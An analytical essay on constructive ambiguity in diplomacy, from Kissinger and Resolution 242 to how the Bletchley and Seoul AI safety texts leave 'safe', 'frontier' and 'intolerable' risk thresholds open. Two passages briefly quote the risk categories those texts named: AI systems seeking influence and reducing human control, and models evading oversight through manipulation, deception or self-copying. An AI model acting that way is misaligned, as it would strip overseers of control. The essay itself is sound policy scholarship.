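# Constructive ambiguity in international AI safety declarations and company commitments

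## What constructive ambiguity means in diplomacy

Constructive ambiguity is wording that negotiators deliberately leave open to different readings, so that parties who disagree can each sign a text under their own reading without first settling the point that divides them. CIE, an organisation that publishes teaching material on Israel, adds that the parties keep their contradictory positions and that the wording hides the conflict between them. Critics call the practice fudging.

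The term is relevant to artificial intelligence because the first international texts on AI risk leave central terms undefined. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union warned of grave harm from the most capable AI models. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for "intolerable" risk. Neither text sets a common standard for judging how grave a risk is. Whether this counts as constructive ambiguity depends on distinctions that diplomats and lawyers drew in much older disputes.

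### Kissinger and the 1970s

Writers generally attribute the phrase "constructive ambiguity" to Henry Kissinger, US national security adviser from 1969 and secretary of state from 1973 to 1977, as the international lawyer Michael Byers notes in *Still agreeing to disagree* (2021). The practice is older, although *When Ambiguity is Destructive*, a Brookings op-ed on the Israeli-Palestinian talks of 2014, credits Kissinger with using it first. Dražen Pehar's *Diplomatic Ambiguity* (2005) quotes François de Callières, who wrote an influential eighteenth-century treatise on negotiation, complaining that equivocal treaty terms gave a ruler a pretext for going back to war. Resolution 242 of the UN Security Council, a famously ambiguous text, also predates Kissinger's time in office. The name dates from the 1970s, as perhaps does the habit of treating the practice as a method.

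Kissinger used constructive ambiguity in negotiations after the Yom Kippur War of October 1973. Israeli troops had encircled Egypt's Third Army, and the Security Council had demanded a return to the lines of 22 October. In the six-point agreement of November, Egypt and Israel promised immediate talks "to settle the question of the return to the October 22 positions" within a wider agreement on separating their forces. Egypt could read this as requiring a return to those lines, while Israel could read it as requiring only talks about them. The ambiguity did not have to last long. *Henry A. Kissinger as Negotiator* (Sebenius and Green, 2014) recounts how eight days of shuttle diplomacy in January 1974 produced a disengagement accord, after which the old lines lost their importance.

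For the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, Kissinger first proposed a bland joint statement. The Chinese premier, Chou Enlai, refused it and demanded that each government set out its own positions, so more than half of the finished text states disagreements openly. Its ambiguity concerned Taiwan and carried over into the 1979 text on diplomatic relations. The Japan Times' *Beijing flubs art of ambiguity in Nobel affair* (2010) points out that the United States "recognizes" the government in Beijing as the sole legal government of China, but only "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese version used *chengren*, which can mean anything from acknowledging something to agreeing with it. According to the newspaper, the two countries might not have established relations without such wording, which is plausible but impossible to verify.

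### Ambiguity and four things people confuse with it

Pehar, who wrote his doctorate on the subject, defines ambiguity as a pattern of language that can carry several incompatible meanings, where the reader cannot decide which one it conveys. "The spy put out the torch" may mean that the spy displayed the torch or extinguished it. The reader knows both possible meanings and often needs only more context to tell which applies. Pehar calls an ambiguity diplomatic when it performs an important diplomatic function. In a peace agreement, for example, the drafter hopes to meet conflicting demands for a time because each party attends to a different meaning.

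Ambiguity in this sense is narrower than in everyday use. It requires separate readings that one could write down, and many texts that leave a matter open don't have them. The table compares ambiguity with four other ways of leaving a matter open.

| Kind of openness | What remains open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Which of several separate readings holds | The 1999 Rambouillet draft on Kosovo based a final settlement on "the will of the people", which might or might not mean a referendum on independence. |
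| Vagueness | Where the boundary of a term lies | In Resolution 242 the Security Council asked for a progress report "as soon as possible". |
| Generality | Which of the many cases under a broad term the parties mean | A 1974 UN charter covered compensation for expropriated foreign property in terms broad enough to hold both sides' positions. |
| Silence | The whole answer, because the text has no rule on the point | The 1979 convention against hostage-taking contains neither a grant nor a denial of a right to rescue hostages abroad by force. |
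| Delegation | The answer, which a named person or body is to supply | The Rambouillet draft made the head of an international mission the final interpreter of its civilian provisions. |

Practitioners themselves conflate these kinds. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Byers 2004) quotes Jorge Castañeda, who describes the 1974 compensation clause as a formula general and abstract enough to contain both positions, then says he is tempted to call it deliberately ambiguous. The difference matters once someone tries to settle what the text leaves open. The parties can resolve an ambiguity by choosing a reading, but to resolve a vague term they must draw a line, with a number or a test, and there may be no natural place for it. A general term needs a list of cases, a silence needs a new provision, and a delegated question needs the delegate to act. The kinds also differ as evidence of intent. Nearly every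 ordinary adjective is vague, so a vague word in a treaty proves little about what its drafters intended.

Several kinds of ambiguity can occur in one document and affect each other. At Rambouillet the Kosovo Albanian delegation wanted the word "referendum" in the text, but the mediators refused both that and "explicit will". According to Pehar, American diplomats then assured the Albanians privately that the clause meant a referendum, while the European mediator advised the Serbian president to record the Serbian reading in a side letter. The wording allowed both readings, but the draft also gave the head of the mission the final say on civilian matters, so the Serbian reading would hold only if that official agreed with it. The letter never came, the talks collapsed on 19 March 1999, and NATO began its air strikes five days later. Pehar concludes that the United States used the ambiguity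 as an instrument of power. His evidence for this motive is thin, resting largely on a remark by one aide to the secretary of state, and he concedes that he may have missed memoirs with a different account. Whatever the motive was, the Serbian reading still depended on the official who would interpret the text.

Constructive ambiguity also differs from strategic ambiguity, the usual term for a government's deliberate vagueness about its own plans. According to YaleGlobal, ambiguity can serve the common good when all sides of a negotiation agree to it, but governments do better to avoid practising it alone.

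### Resolution 242

The standard case is *Resolution 242*, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously on 22 November 1967. In the Six-Day War that June, Israel had captured the Sinai peninsula, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights. The Council called for a peace that should include two principles: Israeli withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict" and the right of every state in the area to live within "secure and recognized boundaries".

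The ambiguity comes from a missing "the". In English, a plural noun without an article can refer to a whole class or only part of it. A notice that asks guests to return towels borrowed from the pool means all the towels, while a report that thieves took paintings from a museum usually means some of the paintings. "Territories occupied" can have either meaning. French requires a choice between them. Fanack's *UNSC Resolution 242 November 22 1967*, an annotated copy of the resolution, gives the official French wording as withdrawal "des territoires occupés", where *des* combines "from" and "the". In that version, Israel was to leave all the occupied territories.

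Each side read its own demand into the text. The Soviet delegate had told the UN Security Council during the debates that the central issue was withdrawal from all the Arab territories Israel had occupied, and the Arab states agreed. Israel, with American support, saw room to revise the pre-war borders. The preamble stresses that no state may acquire territory by war, which favours full withdrawal, but the resolution also refers to "secure" boundaries, which need not be the old ones. Procedure did little to settle the dispute. Milestone Documents' *UN Security Council Resolution 242 on the Arab-Israeli Conflict* notes that the Council voted on the English version, but French was the other working language of the United Nations and its text is official too.

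There is good evidence that the ambiguity was deliberate. Byers quotes the French jurist Guy de Lacharrière, who reported that some delegations would accept the text only in English and others only in French, so the ambiguity became a condition of adoption. Lacharrière traced the ambiguity to pressing demands from Israel, for which it was a way to limit a defeat. The British government, which had sponsored the draft, later told the House of Commons that it had deliberately left out the word "all". Pehar also observes that the resolution was so brief that it did not specify which party should take which steps, or which land might be open to revision.

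The Brookings op-ed contrasts two framework agreements that Egypt and Israel concluded at Camp David in 1978. One specified full Israeli withdrawal from Sinai in exchange for security provisions, and it became a peace treaty the following year. The parties never implemented the other, which dealt mainly with the Palestinians, and the Oslo Accords of the 1990s again put off the question of borders. The op-ed takes this as proof that clarity works. But Egypt and Israel may have been able to write clear terms for Sinai because they had already struck the bargain, in which case the clear wording resulted from their agreement and did little to cause it.

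Neither reading of the 1967 phrase ever prevailed. *Forty Years without Resolve* later examined whether the resolution had helped or hindered peace. In July 2024 the International Court of Justice advised that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful. It based this opinion on the ban on acquiring territory by force and on the Palestinians' right to self-determination, not on the meaning of the missing "the".

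### Agreement without agreed reasons

People can also agree on a text or a practice and disagree only about the reasons for it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this "incompletely theorized agreement" in a 1995 *Harvard Law Review* article. One of his examples is the protection of endangered species. Some people may support a law protecting them because they believe humans have duties to nature, others because they worry about the stability of ecosystems, and others because they hope for new medicines.

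The difference from constructive ambiguity appears when someone applies the text. If a developer asks whether he may drain a marsh where a protected frog lives, the law's supporters give him the same answer for different reasons. An Israeli and an Egyptian diplomat asked in 1968 whether Resolution 242 required withdrawal from all of Sinai would have given different answers. Sunstein's parties can therefore act on their agreement at once. Their agreement can fail later, when their reasons lead to different answers, as with a species that has no conceivable use in medicine.

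Constructive ambiguity overlaps with Sunstein's concept of incompletely theorized agreement, which extends to people who endorse an abstract principle, such as equality, but disagree about what it requires in particular cases. Their agreement is incomplete in its content as well as its reasons, which is close to what diplomats achieve with broad wording. This wider form of the concept is the relevant one when it is applied to other fields, as Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas did with AI policy.

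The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a well-known example. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in a UNESCO inquiry into its foundations, reported that people with opposing ideologies had agreed on a list of rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

### When a text does not bind

Because the Universal Declaration was not legally binding, its open terms acquire meaning differently from those of a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Where two language versions differ, they look for the meaning that best reconciles them. If the parties have accepted a court's jurisdiction, the court can apply these rules to settle a dispute. A non-binding declaration creates no legal duty for a court to enforce, so courts do not ordinarily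 rule on what its terms mean.

Even a legally binding text may have no court to settle what it means. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1441 on Iraq unanimously in November 2002, after eight weeks of negotiation. In it, the Council found Iraq in "material breach" of earlier resolutions, warned of "serious consequences", and agreed to meet "to consider the situation" if inspectors reported a further failure to comply. Britain later argued that "consider" did not mean "decide", so an invasion needed no new vote. France and Russia held that the Council had not authorised an invasion. Byers finds both positions at least plausible and thinks the members knowingly accepted the ambiguity. He cites press reports that the French ambassador privately advised Washington to skip a second resolution and rely on its own reading of the first. No court had jurisdiction over the dispute, and the United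 States and Britain acted on their interpretation in March 2003.

A non-binding text also lacks the threat of a legal breach. A government that departs from it owes no compensation and need not defend itself in legal terms. The meaning of an open phrase then depends on what the signatories do, whether anyone publicises the gap between their words and their conduct, and whether they later write a more exact text. All of this happened with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states, including the Soviet Union, made broad, non-binding promises on human rights. The next year, Soviet dissidents founded a group in Moscow to document violations. Governments argued about compliance at regular follow-up conferences, and by 1990 the participating states had agreed on far more detailed commitments.

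Scholars disagree about whether open wording helps or hinders such a process. Richard Bilder, cited by Byers, argued that even an equivocal written agreement can set up institutions and terms of debate that make a more genuine one easier to reach. Thomas Franck, cited by Pehar, argued that an indeterminate rule does less to encourage compliance, since a party can easily justify ignoring it. Security Council Report's study of the Council's resolutions also links clear language to a better chance of effectiveness. These claims are compatible, because an open text may bring parties back to negotiations and still have little effect on their behaviour in the meantime. Non-binding status also makes motives harder to read, because a government that risks little by signing has less reason to fight over each word.

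### Three questions for any open text

Ambiguity is often unintentional. Byers regards this kind as an almost inevitable result of negotiations in which delegates must reconcile divergent interests in a hurry. An undefined term is not enough to show that ambiguity was intended. That requires evidence from the drafting history, such as the delegations in 1967 that would accept only one language version, or the failed proposal in 2002 to require a further Council decision before any use of force.

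Ambiguous wording can hide either disagreement or ignorance. In 1967 every government concerned knew which land it meant, so the wording hid a disagreement. In other negotiations the parties may share an aim but not know how to state a limit. A rough test is to imagine each party writing down its own definition in private. If the definitions conflict, the parties disagree, and only bargaining or pressure can resolve that. If none of them can write a definition, they need research before they can bargain, though the research may uncover a disagreement that nobody had noticed.

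Resolution 242 provided for a special representative, whose progress the Secretary-General was to report to the Council, but it gave nobody the power to rule on the disputed phrase. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which contains contradictory language on whether states must protect plant varieties, at least provides for a review of that provision four years after the organisation's founding agreement entered into force. Even so, Byers suspects that the review favoured one side from the start, because it would take place within a treaty whose purpose was stronger protection. Pehar (2010), in *What does it mean to negotiate an ambiguous peace agreement?*, doubts that procedure is enough. He argues that rival readings are at bottom rival beliefs, and that the parties can only eliminate an ambiguity in a reasoned way by developing shared beliefs.

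## What the Bletchley and Seoul texts define and what they leave open

The first two international summits on AI safety produced three main texts on severe risk from the most capable AI models. The Bletchley Declaration came out of the summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. In Seoul, companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, and ministers from 27 countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement the next day. The leaders of ten countries and the EU also agreed a separate text, which the Australian Government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). None of the three main texts is a treaty, and they leave important terms open in different ways. Much more is known about how the Bletchley text was drafted than about the drafting at Seoul.

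### The Bletchley Declaration

The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) affirms in its first paragraph that AI should be "safe" but never defines the word. "Safe" is ambiguous as well as vague, because it has at least two distinct readings. On a narrow reading, safety concerns catastrophes, such as a model that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon or one that escapes human control. On a broad reading, it also covers harms like discrimination by tenant-screening software. The declaration lists safety beside fairness, bias mitigation and privacy, as if these were separate subjects, which supports the narrow reading. But it also refers to "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI, which implies that other safety risks arise elsewhere and supports the broad reading.

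The British organisers preferred the broad reading. Six days after the summit ended, MPs asked Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk. He replied that he thought it was, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He also predicted "fierce international debate" over how far bias and unequal economic effects count as safety issues, and said that there was a broad range of views. Governments that disagreed on this point could therefore sign the same sentence.

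The warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" gives no number of deaths or sum of money at which serious harm becomes catastrophic, and the phrase "potential for" covers any probability above zero. The signatories express special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about disinformation that frontier systems may amplify, but they describe no particular event. This vagueness matters less than it would in a promise, because the text does not require anyone to act when harm becomes catastrophic.

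The promises have a different kind of qualifier, the word "appropriate", which occurs nine times in about two pages, five of them in the phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate". The most important case is the resolution to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. Only the duty to act depends on a judgement of what is appropriate. The declaration does not formally assign that judgement to anyone, so in practice each government decides for itself, which is close to delegation.

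The signatories are more open about this when they refer to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They use the phrase twice, in saying that countries could classify risks in their own way and in recognising that their policies may differ. In both cases, each state's own law determines the answer. These passages contain little ambiguity because the governments admit that they will do different things. In that respect, they resemble the openly stated disagreements in the Shanghai Communiqué.

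The declaration defines only one of its main terms, "frontier". The term covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with some narrower systems that could cause harm. The definition sets no figure for a model's size, cost or test score, so its scope depends on what "today" means. If "today" is November 2023, every later model as capable as GPT-4, the OpenAI model that then powered the paid version of ChatGPT, belongs to the frontier, and the class grows each year. If "today" is whatever day someone applies the definition, the class contains only the few leading models, and a model leaves it when better ones appear, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

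The second interpretation, in which the standard moves as models improve, fits better with a text about capabilities that nobody yet understands. The companies in Seoul used a nearly identical definition without the word "today's", which makes the moving standard clearer. It remains vague how close a model must come to the most advanced models to "match" them.

### How the Bletchley text changed before the summit

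The British government circulated a draft to the countries it had invited. In *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted passages from the 16 October version. The final declaration differs from those passages in several ways.

| Draft of 16 October 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|
| AI "must be designed, developed, deployed, and used" safely | AI "should be designed, developed, deployed, and used" safely |
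| Harm from "the most dangerous capabilities" | Harm from "the most significant capabilities" |
| "The most significant of these risks arise from" misuse or issues of control | "Substantial risks may arise from" misuse or unintended issues of control |
| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | Issues of control "relating to alignment with human intent" |
| "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

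Most of the changes soften the language. "Dangerous" appears four times in the passages that Milligan and Deutsch quoted and nowhere in the final text. The negotiators also replaced the image of AI systems seeking influence for themselves with a reference to alignment, the field's term for making a system's behaviour match what people intend. The change from "clear" to "appropriate" metrics bears most directly on vagueness, because it lets a government decide for itself what is good enough instead of having to produce something that others can check.

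The final sentence on the frontier, however, comes with a definition, which the draft sentence quoted by reporters did not. Clifford told MPs that the meaning of frontier AI had been "a contentious issue before we started the process", and he counted the first shared statement of it among the summit's achievements. The definition avoids any number the negotiators might have argued over. The final text also kept the word "catastrophic", which Britain had particularly wanted.

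Neither the reporters nor Clifford identified the governments that asked for the changes. The short timetable may explain some of these changes. Officials aimed to settle the wording by 25 October, nine days after the date of the draft, and Clifford said he had joined the department running the summit only ten weeks before he spoke to MPs. Softer wording is an easy way to satisfy many delegations quickly, whether or not any of them intends to interpret the text differently.

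Clifford's testimony contains the best evidence that the generality was deliberate. After mentioning the well-known differences between China and both Britain and the United States, he said, "We obviously had to keep the declaration relatively high-level". He added that bringing China to the table was nevertheless a huge step forward. An organiser was acknowledging that he gave up detail to keep a party in the agreement, which is what constructive ambiguity is meant to do. But he was describing the declaration as a whole, and he did not say which details Britain had given up or that anyone had chosen a word because it had two meanings.

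The chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee then asked which points had been hardest to agree. Clifford declined to discuss the negotiations but named three themes on which big questions remained. These were the breadth of "safety", the gap between the few countries that make advanced AI and the many that only use it, and open-source models, which their makers release in full for anyone to adapt. Advocates of open release value its transparency, while opponents say that nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is released.

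According to Clifford, the open-source question came up in the communiqué as well as in the roundtables, yet the final declaration does not mention it. This is probably the clearest case in the Bletchley text of silence on a dispute that the negotiators knew about. It is still uncertain whether anyone proposed a sentence on open-source models and then withdrew it.

The European Commission had a plausible motive for wanting the "national circumstances" wording, but there is no direct proof that this is why it was included. Milligan and Deutsch reported that the Commission wanted any agreed approach to fit the EU's AI legislation, which was then still in draft. That legislation sorted uses of AI into categories of risk. The declaration allows for "classifications and categorisations of risk" under each country's legal framework, which would have suited the Commission, but also any government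 that wanted to keep control of its own rules.

In *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start*, published the day the declaration was released, Meyer (2023) found few firm commitments in the text and thought this natural for a first declaration that was also a compromise between rivals with conflicting legal systems. His explanation is reasonable, but he inferred it from the text rather than reporting it from the negotiations. No official or journalist has given a comparable account of "serious", "catastrophic" or "as appropriate". Nothing shows that anyone left those terms open on purpose, and all of them are common in diplomatic texts on other subjects.

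### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The company text has eight numbered paragraphs and a few footnotes. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| Paragraph | What the companies promise | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks across a model's life, including before they deploy it | Whether to do so before and during training, and whether to use outside evaluations ("as appropriate") |
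| II | To set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close a model comes to them | Where the thresholds lie |
| III | To explain how they will choose and apply safeguards | Which safeguards are enough |
| IV | To set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme to stop | How to measure the risk that remains after safeguards |
| V | To keep investing in their ability to do all this, including the definition of thresholds | How much to invest |
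| VI | To keep to paragraphs I-V and assign staff and resources to them | What happens if a company does not |
| VII | To publish how they carry out the commitments | What they may withhold as risky or commercially sensitive |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks and compliance | Whether outsiders take part ("if at all") |

Some of these provisions give companies wide discretion. A company could comply with paragraph VIII by explaining that no outsider takes part. It may withhold commercial information under paragraph VII when disclosure would do harm disproportionate to the benefit to society. The company makes that judgement itself, at least initially.

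Paragraph II contains the central term. The companies promise to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The clause does not say who deems them intolerable, but the surrounding text leaves little doubt that the companies do, since they set the thresholds, assess whether a model has crossed them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This delegation is unusual because the Seoul text has 16 interpreters, whereas the Rambouillet draft had a single final one. All 16 companies could give different answers without breaking the commitments.

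Its other terms do little to narrow the company's choice of threshold. It defines the threshold and intolerable risk in terms of each other. Mitigation is presumably adequate when it keeps the risk below that threshold, and "severe" is not defined.

All of paragraph IV depends on where each company sets its thresholds. It contains the strongest promise in any of the three texts. "In the extreme", the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. This goes further than a promise to withhold a finished product because it also covers development. But it might often stop a company with low thresholds and never affect one with high thresholds.

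The word "threshold" is also ambiguous. A footnote allows companies to define thresholds using model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. If a company chooses a capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, a filter that blocks such requests lowers the risk, but the model still has the ability. The threshold can then only work as a trigger, a point at which the company must add safeguards. If the company instead chooses a level of risk, such as a given chance of mass casualties, the threshold can work as a limit that the model must stay under once the safeguards are in place. Paragraph II fits the trigger reading better, because it concerns risks that would be intolerable unless mitigated. Paragraph IV fits the limit reading, because it requires the remaining risk to stay below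 the same thresholds. The text does not specify which meaning applies, and nothing indicates that its drafters noticed the difference.

The companies did accept some constraints on how they fill in the term:

- They must publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, which gave them until February 2025.
- They should explain how they decided on their thresholds.
- They should give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk.
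- They should take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate".
- Their thresholds should agree with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party.
- It should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.
- If their approach changes, they will give their reasons in public.

The framework and the public reasons are undertakings, while the text uses the weaker "should" for the explanation, the examples, the outside input and the test for a breach. Of these, the examples probably limit a company's freedom most, because an outsider can compare a described situation with what a released model does. The footnote on breaches would be equally useful if it specified who must be able to assess whether a threshold has been breached. As written, a threshold that only the company's own staff can check would satisfy it.

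Outsiders can at least check whether companies met the deadline. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies with published policies. By then, 20 companies had made the commitments. Each policy gives the term its own meaning.

The text spells out the delegation, so the drafters must have intended it, but their reason is harder to establish. The preamble refers to "the evolving state of the science", and in paragraph V the companies promise to keep improving how they define thresholds, which suggests that the drafters regarded the definition as unfinished research. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, gives no account of the negotiations, but it quotes many of the people involved. Anna Makanju of OpenAI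 welcomed the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science", and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield praised the flexibility of the commitments. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, called international agreement on "red lines" vital and was pleased that many parties had agreed to set them out, although strictly each had agreed to set out its own. Yi Zeng, who directs an AI research centre in China, came closest to addressing this difficulty when he said that thresholds "need to be interoperable".

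None of the press-release statements described a dispute that the word "intolerable" was meant to cover. Because they were written for a press release, the omission is weak evidence that there was no dispute. But nothing on the public record shows that the drafters left "intolerable" undefined because the companies had conflicting definitions in mind. There is no equivalent of the drafting evidence on Resolution 242, or even of Clifford's remark about keeping a text high-level.

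### The Seoul Ministerial Statement

On 22 May, a day after the company announcement, ministers took up the governments' share of the work. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, explained the division in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*. Companies would establish the levels of risk "beyond which they won't release their models", and countries would collaborate on the thresholds "where risks become severe". If both had done so, the governments' work would have defined "severe", the word that the companies' own thresholds depend on.

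The ministers were more specific than the signatories at Bletchley about what could make a risk severe. In the "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognise two cases:

- A model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means to deliver them.
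- A model could evade human oversight, for example by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission.

The Bletchley signatories had mentioned only biotechnology and "issues of control". In Seoul, ministers replaced these broad terms with events that a laboratory can at least try to test for. They also tied the weapons case to existing law, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and Security Council Resolution 1540. The passage on oversight brings back, in more technical language, something like the image of AI systems reducing human control that negotiators had cut from the Bletchley draft seven months earlier.

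However, "meaningfully" is vague, and a test would need to specify how much help counts and compared with what, perhaps an internet search or a textbook. The ministers mention non-state actors but not governments that might use a model for the same purpose. Their severe risks do not include cybersecurity, one of the special concerns at Bletchley. They also say only that severe risks "could be posed" by the capabilities they describe, so they agree on which capabilities to consider when setting a threshold but don't set one.

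They left the threshold itself for later. In the closing section, they plan to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the point at which risks would be severe without appropriate safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. Their stated ambition is "developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the summit in France. The UK government described this cautious plan more boldly, as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds".

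This resembles in structure the promise of talks that Egypt and Israel made in November 1973, but it includes a date, so anyone can check whether the governments' proposals came. It doesn't give any particular body the job of writing them. The international scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had a chair and a secretariat, but under the British plan of October 2023 its job was to summarise existing research. The ministers asked AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, to share good practice and help establish testing guidelines, which is also different from deciding how much risk is too much.

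No negotiator has publicly explained why the ministers chose to plan thresholds instead of setting them. The ministers acknowledge a need for more empirical data on certain risks, and they call such data important for systems that act with little supervision. This supports the view that they lacked the knowledge to set thresholds, although a government that did not want a threshold could have said the same.

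### Who signed, and what precision cost

The lists of signatories differ by five countries. China, Brazil and Ireland joined the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul Ministerial Statement, while Mexico and New Zealand signed the Ministerial Statement without having been at Bletchley. The other 25 countries and the EU are on both lists. The Seoul text's greater precision may have led China not to sign, which would suggest that clearer terms can lose signatories, but the lists alone don't establish this.

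The attendance record makes the comparison harder to use. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the main participants in the ministers' sessions. The list includes China but not Brazil or Ireland, which may have stayed away. But it also omits nine countries that adopted the statement, among them Italy, Kenya and Mexico. Either the list is incomplete or a country could adopt the statement without taking part, so absence from the list does not explain a missing signature. Unlike Brazil and China, Ireland belongs to the EU, which adopted the statement. New Zealand signed the later, more specific text first, in May 2024, and joined the Bletchley Declaration only on 23 October.

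China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the statement. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported this the same day, and the British announcement said that China had "engaged in" the discussions on AI safety. Neither gave a reason. China may have objected to the plan for thresholds, but it may equally have objected to something else in the statement, such as the role for external evaluations of models, or to signing alongside the other countries. The Bletchley and Seoul texts differ in too many ways for China's missing signature to show which difference mattered.

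Clifford's testimony about Bletchley supports the idea that a more demanding agreement has fewer members, though for reasons unrelated to wording. Alongside the declaration, the British government arranged an agreement on testing new models before their release, and invited only governments it considered "like-minded" to discuss it. Clifford said China was never going to be included because the testing was intrusive, the countries did not cooperate on security, and Chinese and Western companies served separate markets. He insisted that there had been no disagreement with China over the agreement. The organisers had chosen the smaller group before anyone could find out what China would accept.

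Chinese companies, meanwhile, accepted the text with the strongest promise. Zhipu.ai was one of the original 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its thresholds. MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic. Because each company could set its own thresholds, the promise was much easier to accept than one with a limit that governments had agreed on.

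## The case that undefined terms made later agreement possible

Defenders of open wording see an easily signed text, such as the Seoul commitments, as a reasonable first stage, because it can become more exact after all the important parties have joined. If the text were exact from the start, parties that refused to sign would stay outside it altogether.

### Shared policies, different reasons

The fullest argument of this kind about AI, Stix and Maas's *Bridging the Gap* (2021), predates the summits and addresses a split among researchers rather than states. Some researchers concentrated on harms that AI was already causing, such as biased algorithms, and others on the long-term dangers of far more capable systems. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups make what Sunstein calls incompletely theorized agreements, supporting the same policies for different reasons. For example, both might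 want more caution in publishing research, one group because criminals could misuse it now and the other because it might hasten the development of dangerous systems.

In their proposal, Stix and Maas assume that policymakers listen more to a united group of experts than to rival factions. They also thought that the two groups disagreed less in practice than they seemed to, and that time was short because interests and public perceptions of AI would soon harden. As precedents they cite the biologists who set shared standards for recombinant DNA at the Asilomar conference in 1975, and the scientists whose work prepared the way for the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles. As a failure they cite nanotechnology, where a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 left a caricature of the field.

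Stix and Maas limit their argument to parties that are unlikely to settle their disagreement soon and that share an urgent practical problem. A disagreement may be hard to settle because it is ethical, because nobody knows how to get the evidence that would resolve it, or because there is no time to argue it through. They concede that others may dispute both the urgency of AI issues and the difficulty of settling them.

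Stix and Maas also admit weaknesses in the idea. People who skip the argument about reasons may not know where their agreement ends, so it can break down suddenly when the technology changes. Such an agreement is a stopgap, and adopting one too early may cut short a debate that would have led everyone to a better policy. The parties may also agree only on a vague principle. Stix and Maas contrast a certification scheme with specified safety tests, which people can carry out, with the principle that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". They call agreement at that level "worst-of-both-worlds" because it discourages people from examining their differences and produces no policy.

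By that standard, the Bletchley statement that AI should be "safe" is a poor example of what they recommend. The Seoul commitments fit better because publishing a safety framework is something a company can do, not because of the word "intolerable".

The Cambridge researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) made a similar distinction on the first day of the Bletchley summit. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, he saw in the text "far more room for agreement than is often perceived", but said the test would be cooperation on concrete steps. He hoped the Seoul summit would bring consensus on international standards and monitoring, including which standards had to be international and which each country could set for itself.

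### From a shared phrase to a common standard

Climate negotiators have used open wording in this way for decades. Sue Biniaz, who was the US government's lead climate lawyer for nearly thirty years, explained the reasoning in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CleanLaw EP112 Transcript* (2026). A framework convention is a general treaty under which governments later adopt more specific ones. She said it demands little at first to "bring parties in and not scare them away", and the stringent provisions come later. She thought that if the emissions paragraphs in the 1992 climate convention had been really clear, someone would probably have found them unacceptable.

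Biniaz's earlier account of drafting techniques, *Comma but Differentiated Responsibilities* (2016), is more guarded. It lists deliberate imprecision and postponement among the tools that "resolved" (her quotation marks) an issue by sidestepping it.

Something else has to happen before an open phrase becomes a standard. The optimistic account depends on four steps:

1. Rivals accept a phrase that each of them can live with, and so join the same process.
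2. Along with the phrase, they accept a duty to report what they are doing about the shared aim. To do so, each has to write down its own interpretation.
3. Someone compares the reports and finds differences that were invisible while everyone used the same word.
4. Members with lax interpretations have to defend them, while strict members want their rivals to bear the same costs. Both then have a reason to accept a common standard.

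The last step is the least certain. A member that sees its rivals doing less may relax its own standard instead of asking them to tighten theirs. Its choice depends largely on whether voters, customers, legislators or courts reward the stricter members.

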